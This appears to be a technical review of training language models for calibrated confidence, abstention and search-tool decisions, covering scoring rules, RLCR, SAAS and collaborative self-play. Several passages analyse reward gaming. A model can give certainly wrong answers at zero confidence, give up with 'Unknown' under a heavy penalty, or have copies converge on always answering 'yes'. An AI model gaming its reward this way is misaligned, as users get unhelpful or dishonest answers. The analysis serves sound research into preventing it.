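# Training language models for calibration and tool use without ground-truth labels

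## Calibration, tool use and the labels they usually need

A language model can answer many questions from its weights alone, using what researchers call parametric knowledge. Many current models can also call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. They can hedge by marking an answer as uncertain, or abstain by giving no answer. Choosing well among these options is a different skill from recalling facts. Developers usually teach it with reference answers, which they treat as correct when they score a model. Many hard questions have no reference answer, so researchers have proposed other training signals, such as agreement among a model's own answers or games between several copies of a model. Some of the resulting methods are called "label-free" or "weakly supervised" and still use labels at some step.

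*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) introduces collaborative self-play, a training game for several copies of one model, with an example question about where most of the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One copy searches, finds a passage about the Forges de Pompey near Nancy, and answers with that name. Another copy has no suitable search tool, so it guesses Australia from memory and marks the answer as a hedge. The answer is wrong, but the hedge gives anyone who sees it a reason not to rely on the guess.

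Whether a model should answer from memory, search or abstain depends on its chance of being correct with and without a search, the resources the search uses, and the harm of a wrong answer compared with no answer. If the model can't search, and a correct answer scores 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −w, then answering with probability p of being correct scores p − w(1 − p) on average. This is better than abstaining when p is above w/(1 + w). The threshold is 80% when w = 4 and zero when w = 0, so a model with no penalty for wrong answers should always guess.

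Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks in effect set w to zero, and that optimising models for them rewards bluffing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, in effect sets w to 1, so a wrong answer cancels a right one and a refusal leaves the score unchanged. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon is the best at declining, giving a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score.

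### Calibration and selective prediction

A threshold such as 80% is useful only if the model's stated confidence can be trusted. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Suppose a model answers ten questions with these results.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
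|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 100% | 10 points too low |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 10 points too high |

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the absolute gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here that gives ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 percentage points. If all ten answers go into a single bin, however, the average confidence and the share correct are both 70%, so the error is zero. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out this sensitivity to the bins. They prefer the Brier score, which needs no bins and is a proper scoring rule (one that gives the best average score when the speaker reports its true belief). Ten answers are also far too few to show that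 this model is miscalibrated, since a model that is right 90% of the time will get five out of five in 59% of such runs.

Real models show the pattern in the table, with too little confidence on easy questions and too much on hard ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered test of 11 models from 2025 and earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right. They were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. On the hardest items of a life expectancy task, which required guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence when their true chance of being right was about 10%.

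ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, some as recent as early 2026, on 200 four-option questions. Five of the 15 had a worse Brier score than a program that picks at random and always states 25%. The paper's headline finding, that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, rests on thinner evidence. The two models in question have the same Brier score to three decimals, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

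Selective prediction means answering only the questions the model is most confident about. *Trust but Verify* (2026) evaluates it by the error on the answered questions together with coverage, the share of questions answered. If the model in the table answers only when its confidence is 90%, its coverage falls to half and its accuracy rises from 70% to 100%. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) reports a real case, in which gemma-7b's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points when the researchers dropped its least confident answers, which made up under 30% of the total.

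Calibration requires a model's stated probabilities to match its accuracy, but selective prediction only requires higher confidence on the answers more likely to be correct. A model that states 70% for all ten questions and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated on them, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which to answer. If the model in the table had stated 60% and 20% instead of 90% and 50%, its calibration would be much worse and its selection just as good.

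### When a tool call pays

The rule for tools compares two chances. Let p_memory be the chance of being right from memory, p_tool the chance of being right after the call, and c the cost of the call in units of correctness. The model should call the tool when

p_tool − p_memory > c.

If c is 0.1, a search has to add more than ten percentage points to the chance of a right answer. A model with a 30% chance of recalling the ironworks and a 90% chance of naming it after a search should search. For the capital of France, an example from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a search adds almost nothing. For an obscure date that hardly any page records, a search might raise the chance from 5% to 8%. That is too little to justify searching even though confidence is low, so the model should hedge or abstain.

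*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates need from utility. Need is whether the model falls short without help, and it depends on the model and the task. Utility is how much the tool changes the score, so it also depends on the tool and can be negative. Eisenstein and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma2-9b, a small open model, scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1. On biomedical questions, searching PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, raised the score from 0.41 to 0.51, while searching Wikipedia lowered it to 0.37. On questions about lesser-known people and things, Wikipedia raised the score from 0.16 to 0.37, while PubMed lowered it to 0.13.

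Models are poor at deciding for themselves when to search. Wu and colleagues had seven models describe 500 entities from real chat logs, with the option to search the web. Llama3.2-3B searched every time and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B never did, yet both scored 0.70. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it searched every time, and 0.85 when it chose for itself. Taking the better of its results with and without search for each entity would have given 0.94, with searches for 39% of the entities. This is an upper bound, because it relies on hindsight and counts some lucky answers as good decisions. Unneeded searches can also make answers worse. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, described 150 entities well from memory, but search made 48 of those descriptions worse.

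### Three kinds of label

Teaching a model to choose well between answering from memory and searching usually involves three kinds of label. The reference answer is the correct answer, here the Forges de Pompey. The confidence label is how sure this model should be when it answers from memory, say 30%. The tool label is whether this model should search, here yes.

Developers usually compute a model's confidence label by sampling many answers from it, checking them against a reference answer that is the same for every model, and counting how many are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) used 30 samples per question and took the share correct as the true level of confidence. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used ten and, by default, counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. A question that the model gets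 right nine times out of ten is then labeled "I don't know", so the label depends on how cautious the developers chose to be as well as on the model's measured accuracy.

The tool label follows from the tool rule. *CoBRA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs one version of a model that must answer from memory and another that must search, subtracts a penalty for tool use from the score, and compares the results. If one version scores clearly higher, its choice of memory or search becomes the label. Near-ties go into an ambiguous group, as do questions that both versions get wrong, because avoiding the penalty on a wrong answer is no evidence that memory was the better choice. The scores again come from reference answers, so without them the usual source of both the confidence label and the tool label is missing.

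A developer cannot safely copy the confidence label and the tool label from another model or get them from a human annotator, because both depend on what this particular model can answer. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models of similar size. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so one model's right-or-wrong labels would be wrong for the other on a fifth to a quarter of the questions. A much stronger model would probably be a worse source, since it would mark as safe many facts that the weaker model never stored. A human annotator cannot see what the weights store, and so can only guess that the capital of France is safe and an obscure date is not. The tool label also changes with the search engine, as the PubMed and Wikipedia scores show, and both labels can go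 out of date as training changes the model. Eisenstein and colleagues say these skills are hard to teach from worked examples because the examples must be fitted to one model.

An outside model can often predict which questions a given model will get right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that models have no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness, and Ashuach and colleagues found much the same on full test sets. On questions where two models differed, they found that a model's own internal states gave a better prediction, by around 5%, for factual questions but not for mathematics. A model may therefore have less private knowledge of its own correctness than the term "self-knowledge" suggests. However, Ashuach and colleagues trained their outside predictors on the model's answers marked right or wrong, which required reference answers.

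### Why reference answers may be missing

Labels are often missing because they are expensive to produce. One question in *ConfidenceBench* asks for the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, and only someone who has seen the kiosk or some record of it can write the reference answer. One person wrote all 200 of the benchmark's questions by hand, but a training set may need thousands. Long answers are even harder to label because there is no short text to compare them with. For the entity descriptions, Wu and colleagues had a language model extract and verify the claims, and they checked this judge against humans on only 100 examples. Even short answers require a judgment about whether two wordings match. The judge model that Zou and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of 1,000 cases.

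Some questions are disputed, such as whether a drug works if its trials had conflicting results. A label for such a question records one annotator's side of the dispute, so a model trained on these labels learns to predict the annotator's answers.

Other questions are too hard for the people who would label them. Artificial Analysis reports that experts with doctorates score 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, and that skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. The people who wrote those questions supplied the reference answers. But at that rate, an expert labelling a comparable new question would be wrong about one time in three, and human labelling can't provide an answer to a question that no human can answer.

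### Training and game vocabulary

A policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. For the Eiffel Tower question, the policy might assign 50% to searching, 30% to answering at once and 20% to hedging. Training changes these probabilities. A rollout is one sampled run from the question to the final answer, including any search and its results. When several models work together, the rollout includes all their turns.

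Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Its simplest form makes examples of the desired output more probable, so someone has to supply those examples. Reinforcement learning does not need such examples. The model produces rollouts, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes the high-scoring rollouts more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without first training a separate model to predict rewards. Cheng and colleagues used their labels to build pairs in which the correct answer is preferred to "I don't know" on a known question, and "I don't know" is preferred to the wrong answer on an unknown one.

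Training methods use examples, numerical scores or preferences. Ground-truth training derives these from reference answers, but they can come from other sources. Label-free training uses questions without reference answers, though a developer may still use some labels elsewhere, for example to choose settings.

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's reward depends on what the other players do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two copies of a model answer the same yes-or-no questions without seeing each other's replies, and each earns a reward of 1 whenever the replies match. Their honest guesses are "yes" half of the time and match on 90% of the questions. If one copy switched to always saying "yes", it would match the other only half of the time and earn less. Honest answering is an equilibrium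 here, and a scoring scheme with this property is called incentive compatible.

Always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium for the two copies, and it gives a reward of 1 per question, compared with 0.9 for honesty. An equilibrium means only that neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Two copies of one model share their weights, so a training step changes both at once and can move them towards "yes" even though honesty is an equilibrium.

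## Training with reference answers: the standard of comparison

If every training question has a reference answer, a developer can score a model's replies against it, and copies of the model get no reward merely for agreeing with each other. In the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives a reward of 1 when the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 when it doesn't. This makes models more often correct but doesn't reward them for stating their confidence accurately. To train calibration too, researchers make the reward depend on the stated confidence as well as on correctness.

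### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score, treated as a loss, is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers "Forges de Pompey" and believes, correctly, that it has a 0.7 chance of being right. If it states confidence q, its expected loss is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q².

If a model believes its answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct, stating 0.7 gives an expected squared-error loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 1 gives 0.30, and stating 0.5 gives 0.25. For any belief p and stated confidence q, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero only when q = p, so the model minimizes its expected loss by stating its actual belief.

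The squaring is essential because the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence if the loss were the plain gap between confidence and outcome. For questions it gets right 70% of the time, its average loss would be 0.42 if it stated 0.7 but only 0.30 if it stated 1. The log score, the other common proper scoring rule, gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It also rewards honest confidence, but its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1.

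The only feedback in training is whether each rollout was right or wrong, and p is never observed. Over many rollouts, however, the average loss is lowest when the model is calibrated.

### Guessing and abstaining

A correctness-only reward always favours guessing, since a wrong answer scores no lower than abstaining. With a penalty w for wrong answers, guessing raises the expected reward only when the probability p of being correct is above w/(1 + w). A developer who wants the model to answer only when p is above a threshold t can therefore set w = t/(1 − t), which gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold in their instructions. They list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but it corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

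Developers can also directly reward a model for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tested this and found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

A single penalty teaches a model to abstain at a single confidence threshold, but a doctor and a quiz player need different thresholds. If the model states its confidence, each user can apply their own. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for training models to state their confidence by averaging the abstention reward over all thresholds.

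1. Multiply the rewards at threshold t by 1 − t, which keeps them finite. A right answer now earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t.
2. A model that states confidence q answers at every threshold below q and abstains at the others. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q − q²/2 on average and a wrong one −q²/2.
3. Double both, which changes no incentive. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q².

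The result is the reward for correctness minus the Brier loss. A model that does well on it will do well on average across users with different tolerances for error.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

The Brier loss can't serve as the whole reward, because a model can reduce it to zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Giving an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right and stating 70% confidence has an expected loss of 0.21. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by using the combined reward just derived, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A model that states its true chance p of being right receives p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. They prove that other bounded scoring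 rules also work if the reward for a right answer is large enough. No finite reward is large enough for the log score, because its penalty has no upper limit.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed what happens when the balance is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on several datasets, including a modified version of HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the modified version removed two of the source paragraphs at random.

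| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the Brier loss is doubled, an honest model earns p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 0.5. Replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns 0, so giving up is better on hard questions. With the log score, giving up is better whenever p is below about 0.65. On BigMath, a set of maths problems, doubling the Brier loss lowered accuracy on hard questions by less than half a point, but on a harder set, DeepMath-103K, it reduced accuracy to almost zero.

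A reward that is sound in theory can still train a model poorly. Tan and colleagues prove that some rewards are safe against this kind of gaming, but training with one of them, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, lost 13 to 20 points of accuracy on DeepMath-103K.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) prevents deliberate wrong answers differently, by having the model write its answer first and then training only how it states its confidence in that answer. This lets the method use the log score alone, with limits on how close the confidence can come to 0 or 1.

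### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified HotpotQA. They compared RLCR with correctness-only training and with a separate classifier trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error, in percentage points, on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training.

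| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and almost removed the calibration error there. On the other datasets, correctness-only training worsened calibration, while RLCR roughly halved the error measured before training. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model reached 9 points without this analysis.

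In a second experiment, on maths, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 26 to 10 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The separate classifier had the same calibration error and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. The classifier requires a second large model but is a strong alternative on familiar questions.

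Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Calibration error fell from 35 to 2 points, and accuracy stayed at 63%. The same model's calibration error on medical exam questions fell from 45 to 11 points. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, calibration error barely changed, from 28 to 29 points, but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. On that test, training improved how the model ranked answers by confidence but didn't correct its overall level of confidence.

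Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and found a larger loss of accuracy. Correctness-only training raised the model's average confidence from about 88% to above 98%. RLCR improved calibration, but its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 4.3% below that of their own method, which was as accurate as correctness-only training.

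This is consistent with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible policy, whereas Ma and colleagues analyse the direction of a training step. If a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often right, a step that makes right answers more probable also tends to raise average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. Another possible reason is that RLCR gives less incentive than a correctness reward to improve on the hardest questions. Under RLCR, a model that reports its true chance p of being right has an expected reward of p², so raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under a correctness reward.

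Ma and colleagues' method applies a correctness reward to the model's reasoning and a separate calibration reward to the words that state its confidence. The calibration reward uses both the share of correct answers among several rollouts for the same question and the result of the individual rollout. The method reduced calibration error from 43.5 to 12.8 points. Without reference answers, agreement among the rollouts could replace the share of correct answers, but this would reward high confidence in mistakes the model makes consistently.

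The learning algorithm can also undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. GRPO, the basis of most of these experiments, compares each rollout's reward with the average for the same question and, in its standard form, divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that this division made models highly overconfident when they predicted chance events, even with a log-score reward. A surprising outcome should sharply lower a confident forecast, but the division shrinks that correction to the size of an ordinary one. Models trained with PPO or RLOO instead were well calibrated. Damani and colleagues left the division out, as did Tan and colleagues.

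Some tasks do not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) trains a model that chooses among fixed options directly on the scoring rule. With known labels, this has the same optimum as reinforcement learning and avoids the noise from sampling answers. Work on free-text reasoning still combines correctness with Brier loss. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, does this and adds confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

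### Search and tool agents

An agent that receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise is not penalized for searching, so the penalty c in the tool rule is zero. A search is then worth making even if it raises the chance of a correct answer by only one percentage point, and a search that changes nothing does not lower the reward.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that under correctness-only training, rollouts without a search had almost disappeared by step 50. The share of searches that the agent made after it already had enough evidence rose to about half. Training also raised the share of questions that the agent could answer without a search, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

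They then tried a fixed penalty for each search. Accuracy was lower than without it, and training broke down around step 250 as the number of searches fell sharply. In principle, a fixed penalty is the cost c in the tool rule. It may have been too large here, or may have discouraged searching before the agent had learned to search well.

SAAS sets the search penalty separately for each question by comparing rollouts with and without search. If enough of the rollouts without search are right, it penalizes every search. If only rollouts with search are right, it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer. It applies no penalty to unclear cases or wrong answers. The penalties begin only after accuracy on validation questions has stopped improving.

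On seven question sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. Search-R1, a standard agent rewarded for correct answers, averaged 42.9% with 1.25 searches. HiPRAG, which rewards individual search steps, reached 49.8% but used 2.19 searches. SAAS does not need tool labels like those Eisenstein and colleagues give the action-supervised baseline for their game, but Tang and colleagues still need reference answers to decide which rollouts were right.

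Rewarding correct answers can also make search agents overconfident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the average confidence of three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on questions that all three got wrong: one had no tools, one was instructed to use tools, and one was trained to use tools with rewards for correct answers.

| Task and tool | No tools | Tools by instruction | Tools after training |
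|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 maths, code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500, code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools. Search returns noisy text that can seem to support a wrong answer, while running code gives definite feedback. However, the search agents answered factual questions and the code agents solved maths problems, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of tool and subject. Even the code agents were 87% to 89% confident in their wrong answers.

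Search can weaken abstention too. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining unanswerable ones. Excess searching was worst in reasoning models, with noisy search results, and in long conversations.

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents with calibration rewards. They noticed that under RLCR, right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the stated confidence is 0%, which leaves agents little incentive to try. One of their alternatives cuts the weight of the Brier loss to a third. Another guarantees that every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0, but it is a proper scoring rule only if it weights calibration equally for right and wrong answers. Agents trained with this second reward stayed close in accuracy to agents rewarded only for correctness.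 Calibration training reduced calibration error by up to 68%, and the improvement carried over from searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia to searching the live web.

### Weaknesses of training on reference answers

All of these rewards depend on the grader. Suppose a grader rejects one right answer in ten because the wording differs from the reference answer. A model that is right 90% of the time will learn to state 81% confidence, because the Brier loss is lowest when the confidence matches the rate at which the grader accepts its answers. Graders can also accept wrong answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count an answer as correct if its word-overlap score is above 0.5. By that standard, "Forges de Nancy" would be marked correct when the reference answer is "Forges de Pompey", since two of the three words match and the score is 0.67. Kalai and colleagues warn that language-model graders may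 accept incorrect bluffs.

Developers can avoid many grading errors by choosing questions that are easy to grade, but this narrows the training set. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors could make maths training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. Their final set had 15,000 problems from a collection of more than 250,000. Their main experiments also treat every answer as wholly right or wrong, which doesn't suit a long report or a disputed medical question. The models they used had at most about nine billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

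Calibration also transfers imperfectly to other datasets. RLCR's calibration error was 3 points on HotpotQA but 21 on the other datasets, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. After maths training, its error on other subjects was 25 points. Damani and colleagues reduced this to 18 by first fine-tuning the model on worked examples of uncertainty analysis, but its accuracy on those subjects then fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

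This kind of training can't include questions without reference answers, so the model's confidence on those questions depends on transfer. A label-free method that trains directly on them should therefore be compared with RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar datasets (21 or 25 points) as well as on familiar ones (3 points). Even the unfamiliar datasets consist of questions that someone could grade, and the error may be worse on questions that nobody can.

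## Collaborative self-play: rewarding a team for its final answer

In collaborative self-play, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind form a team from several copies of one model and reward the team for reaching a correct final answer with few searches. The method doesn't score the model's stated confidence, as RLCR does, or work out which searches to penalise for each question, as SAAS does. The copies have different search tools, so the team does best when each copy searches only if its own tool is likely to help, and marks its guesses as guesses. After training, the researchers run a single copy alone to see whether it still does both.

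Collaborative self-play rewards the team by comparing its final answer with a reference answer, so it is ground-truth training, even though Eisenstein and colleagues describe its supervision as relatively weak. It removes only the confidence and tool labels, which would mark whether a helper should have hedged or searched. Developers usually compute both labels from reference answers anyway, so removing them doesn't reduce annotation. But developers no longer have to choose a rule for turning reference answers into labels, such as the ten-out-of-ten rule that Cheng and colleagues used.

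### How one game runs

The team has an asker and two helpers. One helper can search Wikipedia by keyword, and the other can search PubMed abstracts by meaning.

1. The asker, which has no tools, receives a question and passes it unchanged to both helpers.
2. Each helper either replies from memory or searches. If it searches, a program adds the passages to the helper's prompt, and the helper chooses its next action.
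3. Each helper gives a short reply and marks it as an answer or as a hedge.
4. The asker sees both replies and their marks, but not which helper sent which. It then gives the team's final answer.
5. A program computes the reward, which is the F1 score of the final answer minus a small cost δ for each search.

If the penalty per search, δ, is 0.02, a team that answers "Forges de Pompey" after one search earns 0.98. It earns 0.96 if both helpers search, and 0 if it answers "Australia" without searching. Eisenstein and colleagues set the penalty low so that it mainly breaks ties between rollouts with the same F1. The game has no option to abstain, because a helper that hedges still gives its best guess.

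All three players share the same weights and differ only in their prompts and tools. The prompts explain each action and give one example. These explanations matter because the reward doesn't depend on how replies are marked. If the helpers marked their good replies as hedges and the asker preferred hedges, the team would earn just as much. But training starts from a model that already uses the marks in their ordinary sense. Before this training, Gemma2-9b passed on the answer 80% of the time when it received one answer and one hedge.

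### Choosing which rollouts to train on

Eisenstein and colleagues use reinforced self-training (ReST), a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model produces rollouts, the developer fine-tunes it on those with high rewards, and the new model produces the next batch. In the simplest version, the developer keeps the best rollout for each question, but that rollout may have earned its reward by luck. Suppose the team plays the same question 32 times with δ at 0.02, and every final answer is either fully right or fully wrong.

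| What the helpers do | Rollouts | Right | Mean reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hedge without searching | 12 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia helper searches and answers, PubMed helper hedges | 16 | 12 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Both search and answer | 4 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

The highest-scoring single rollout is a lucky guess, because it avoids the penalty for searching that every successful search incurs. Training on it would teach the helpers not to search for an answer they recall only one time in twelve.

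To avoid this, Eisenstein and colleagues group the 32 rollouts by the sequence of actions taken, ignoring the text, and find the group with the highest mean reward. In the example, this is the group in which only the Wikipedia helper searches. If the mean is above 0.1, they take the best rollout in that group and use each of its turns as a training example. They fine-tune the model for 2,000 steps and repeat the procedure three times, each time with new rollouts from the latest model.

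Averaging reduces the influence of luck but doesn't remove it. The procedure sets no minimum group size, so a sequence of actions that occurs once and succeeds by luck has a mean reward of nearly 1.

As a side effect, the threshold of 0.1 drops questions on which every sequence of actions fails, the same questions on which a model working alone most needs to hedge. The model learns to hedge mainly from games in which another helper found the answer, and its hedged replies in those games become training targets. A rollout like the one about the Eiffel Tower would train the model to reply "Australia", marked as a hedge.

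*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, tested how much the grouping helps. They trained an assistant to decide whether to answer an ambiguous question directly, give several answers, or ask what the user meant. The reward was F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, minus penalties for asking and for long answers. After one round of training on AmbigQA, a set of questions with several possible meanings, the average reward on ambiguous questions was 2.0 with grouping and −11.5 without it. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents, the difference was only about one point (45.8 and 44.8). F1 on the ambiguous AmbigQA questions was slightly lower with grouping (17.3 compared with 18.4), so the higher reward there came from smaller penalties, not more accurate answers.

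### When one helper searches and the other hedges

Eisenstein and colleagues analyse a simplified game to find when the reward favours the behaviour they want. Each of two helpers either searches and gives an unhedged answer, or guesses and hedges. After a search, helper 1 is right with probability α₁ and helper 2 with probability α₂. Both helpers have the same memory, so a guess from either is right with probability β. The asker prefers an unhedged answer to a hedged one, and chooses between the two with equal probability if both or neither are hedged. Each helper gains 1 if the final answer is right and loses δ if it searched. In the table below, each cell gives helper 1's average payoff, then helper 2's, and ᾱ is the average of α₁ and α₂.

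| | Helper 2 searches | Helper 2 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper 1 searches** | ᾱ − δ, ᾱ − δ | α₁ − δ, α₁ |
| **Helper 1 guesses** | α₂, α₂ − δ | β, β |

Eisenstein and colleagues prove the following about equilibria in which each helper makes a definite choice, assuming that helper 1 has the better tool for the question and that there are no exact ties.

- If α₁ < β + δ, the only equilibrium is that neither helper searches.
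- If α₁ > β + δ, it is an equilibrium for helper 1 to search and helper 2 to hedge.
- That equilibrium is the only one if α₁ > α₂ + 2δ or α₂ < β + δ. If neither condition holds, there is a second equilibrium, in which helper 2 searches and helper 1 hedges.

The comparison of α₁ with β + δ is the tool rule. Helper 2 never gains by searching when helper 1 is already searching, because it would incur δ and the asker's coin flip would lower the team's chance from α₁ to ᾱ. The coin flip also explains the 2δ. If helper 2 is already searching, a search by helper 1 raises the team's chance only from α₂ to the midpoint of α₂ and α₁. This increase is half the gap between the tools, so helper 1 gains only if the gap is more than 2δ.

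For example, before training, Gemma2-9b scored an F1 of 0.51 on the biomedical dataset BioASQ with PubMed, 0.37 with Wikipedia and 0.41 without a search. If we treat these scores as the chances of being right and set δ to 0.02, the payoffs are as follows, with the PubMed helper's first.

| | Wikipedia helper searches | Wikipedia helper guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **PubMed helper searches** | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.49, 0.51 |
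| **PubMed helper guesses** | 0.37, 0.35 | 0.41, 0.41 |

The only equilibrium is the top right cell. There, the PubMed helper's payoff would fall from 0.49 to 0.41 if it stopped searching, and the Wikipedia helper's would fall from 0.51 to 0.42 if it started. In every other cell, at least one helper gains by changing its choice. If neither searches, for example, the PubMed helper can raise its payoff from 0.41 to 0.49 by searching. The result holds for any cost below 0.10, which is the gap between searching PubMed and guessing. At a higher cost, neither helper searches.

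The roles reverse on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, where searching Wikipedia raised the score and searching PubMed lowered it. Eisenstein and colleagues chose these two datasets partly because the tools complement each other. If both tools were good, the helper with the better one could earn more by hedging than by searching. For example, if the tools gave chances of a correct answer of 0.60 and 0.58, with β at 0.41 and δ at 0.02, that helper could earn 0.58 by hedging while the other searched, but only 0.57 by searching as well. It would then be an equilibrium for the helper with the worse tool to search while the other hedged, and a hedge would no longer indicate the less accurate helper.

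With more helpers, the best tool needs a larger lead over the others. Eisenstein and colleagues prove that, with n helpers and a penalty of δ for searching, two conditions guarantee a single equilibrium in which only the best-equipped helper searches: its tool must lead every other tool by more than nδ, and its search must beat a guess by more than δ. When δ is 0.02, this guarantee requires a lead of more than 0.04 with two helpers and more than 0.20 with ten.

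The theorem describes the training only approximately. In the theorem, each helper is penalized only for its own search, but in training every search by anyone lowers the team's reward. The algorithm also compares whole sequences of actions by their mean team reward, so it can favor one equilibrium over another. With the two good tools, the team earns 0.58 on average when the better helper searches and 0.56 when the worse one does. With precise estimates of these means, the algorithm would favor the better helper, but with only 32 rollouts per question, noise could easily hide a difference of 0.02.

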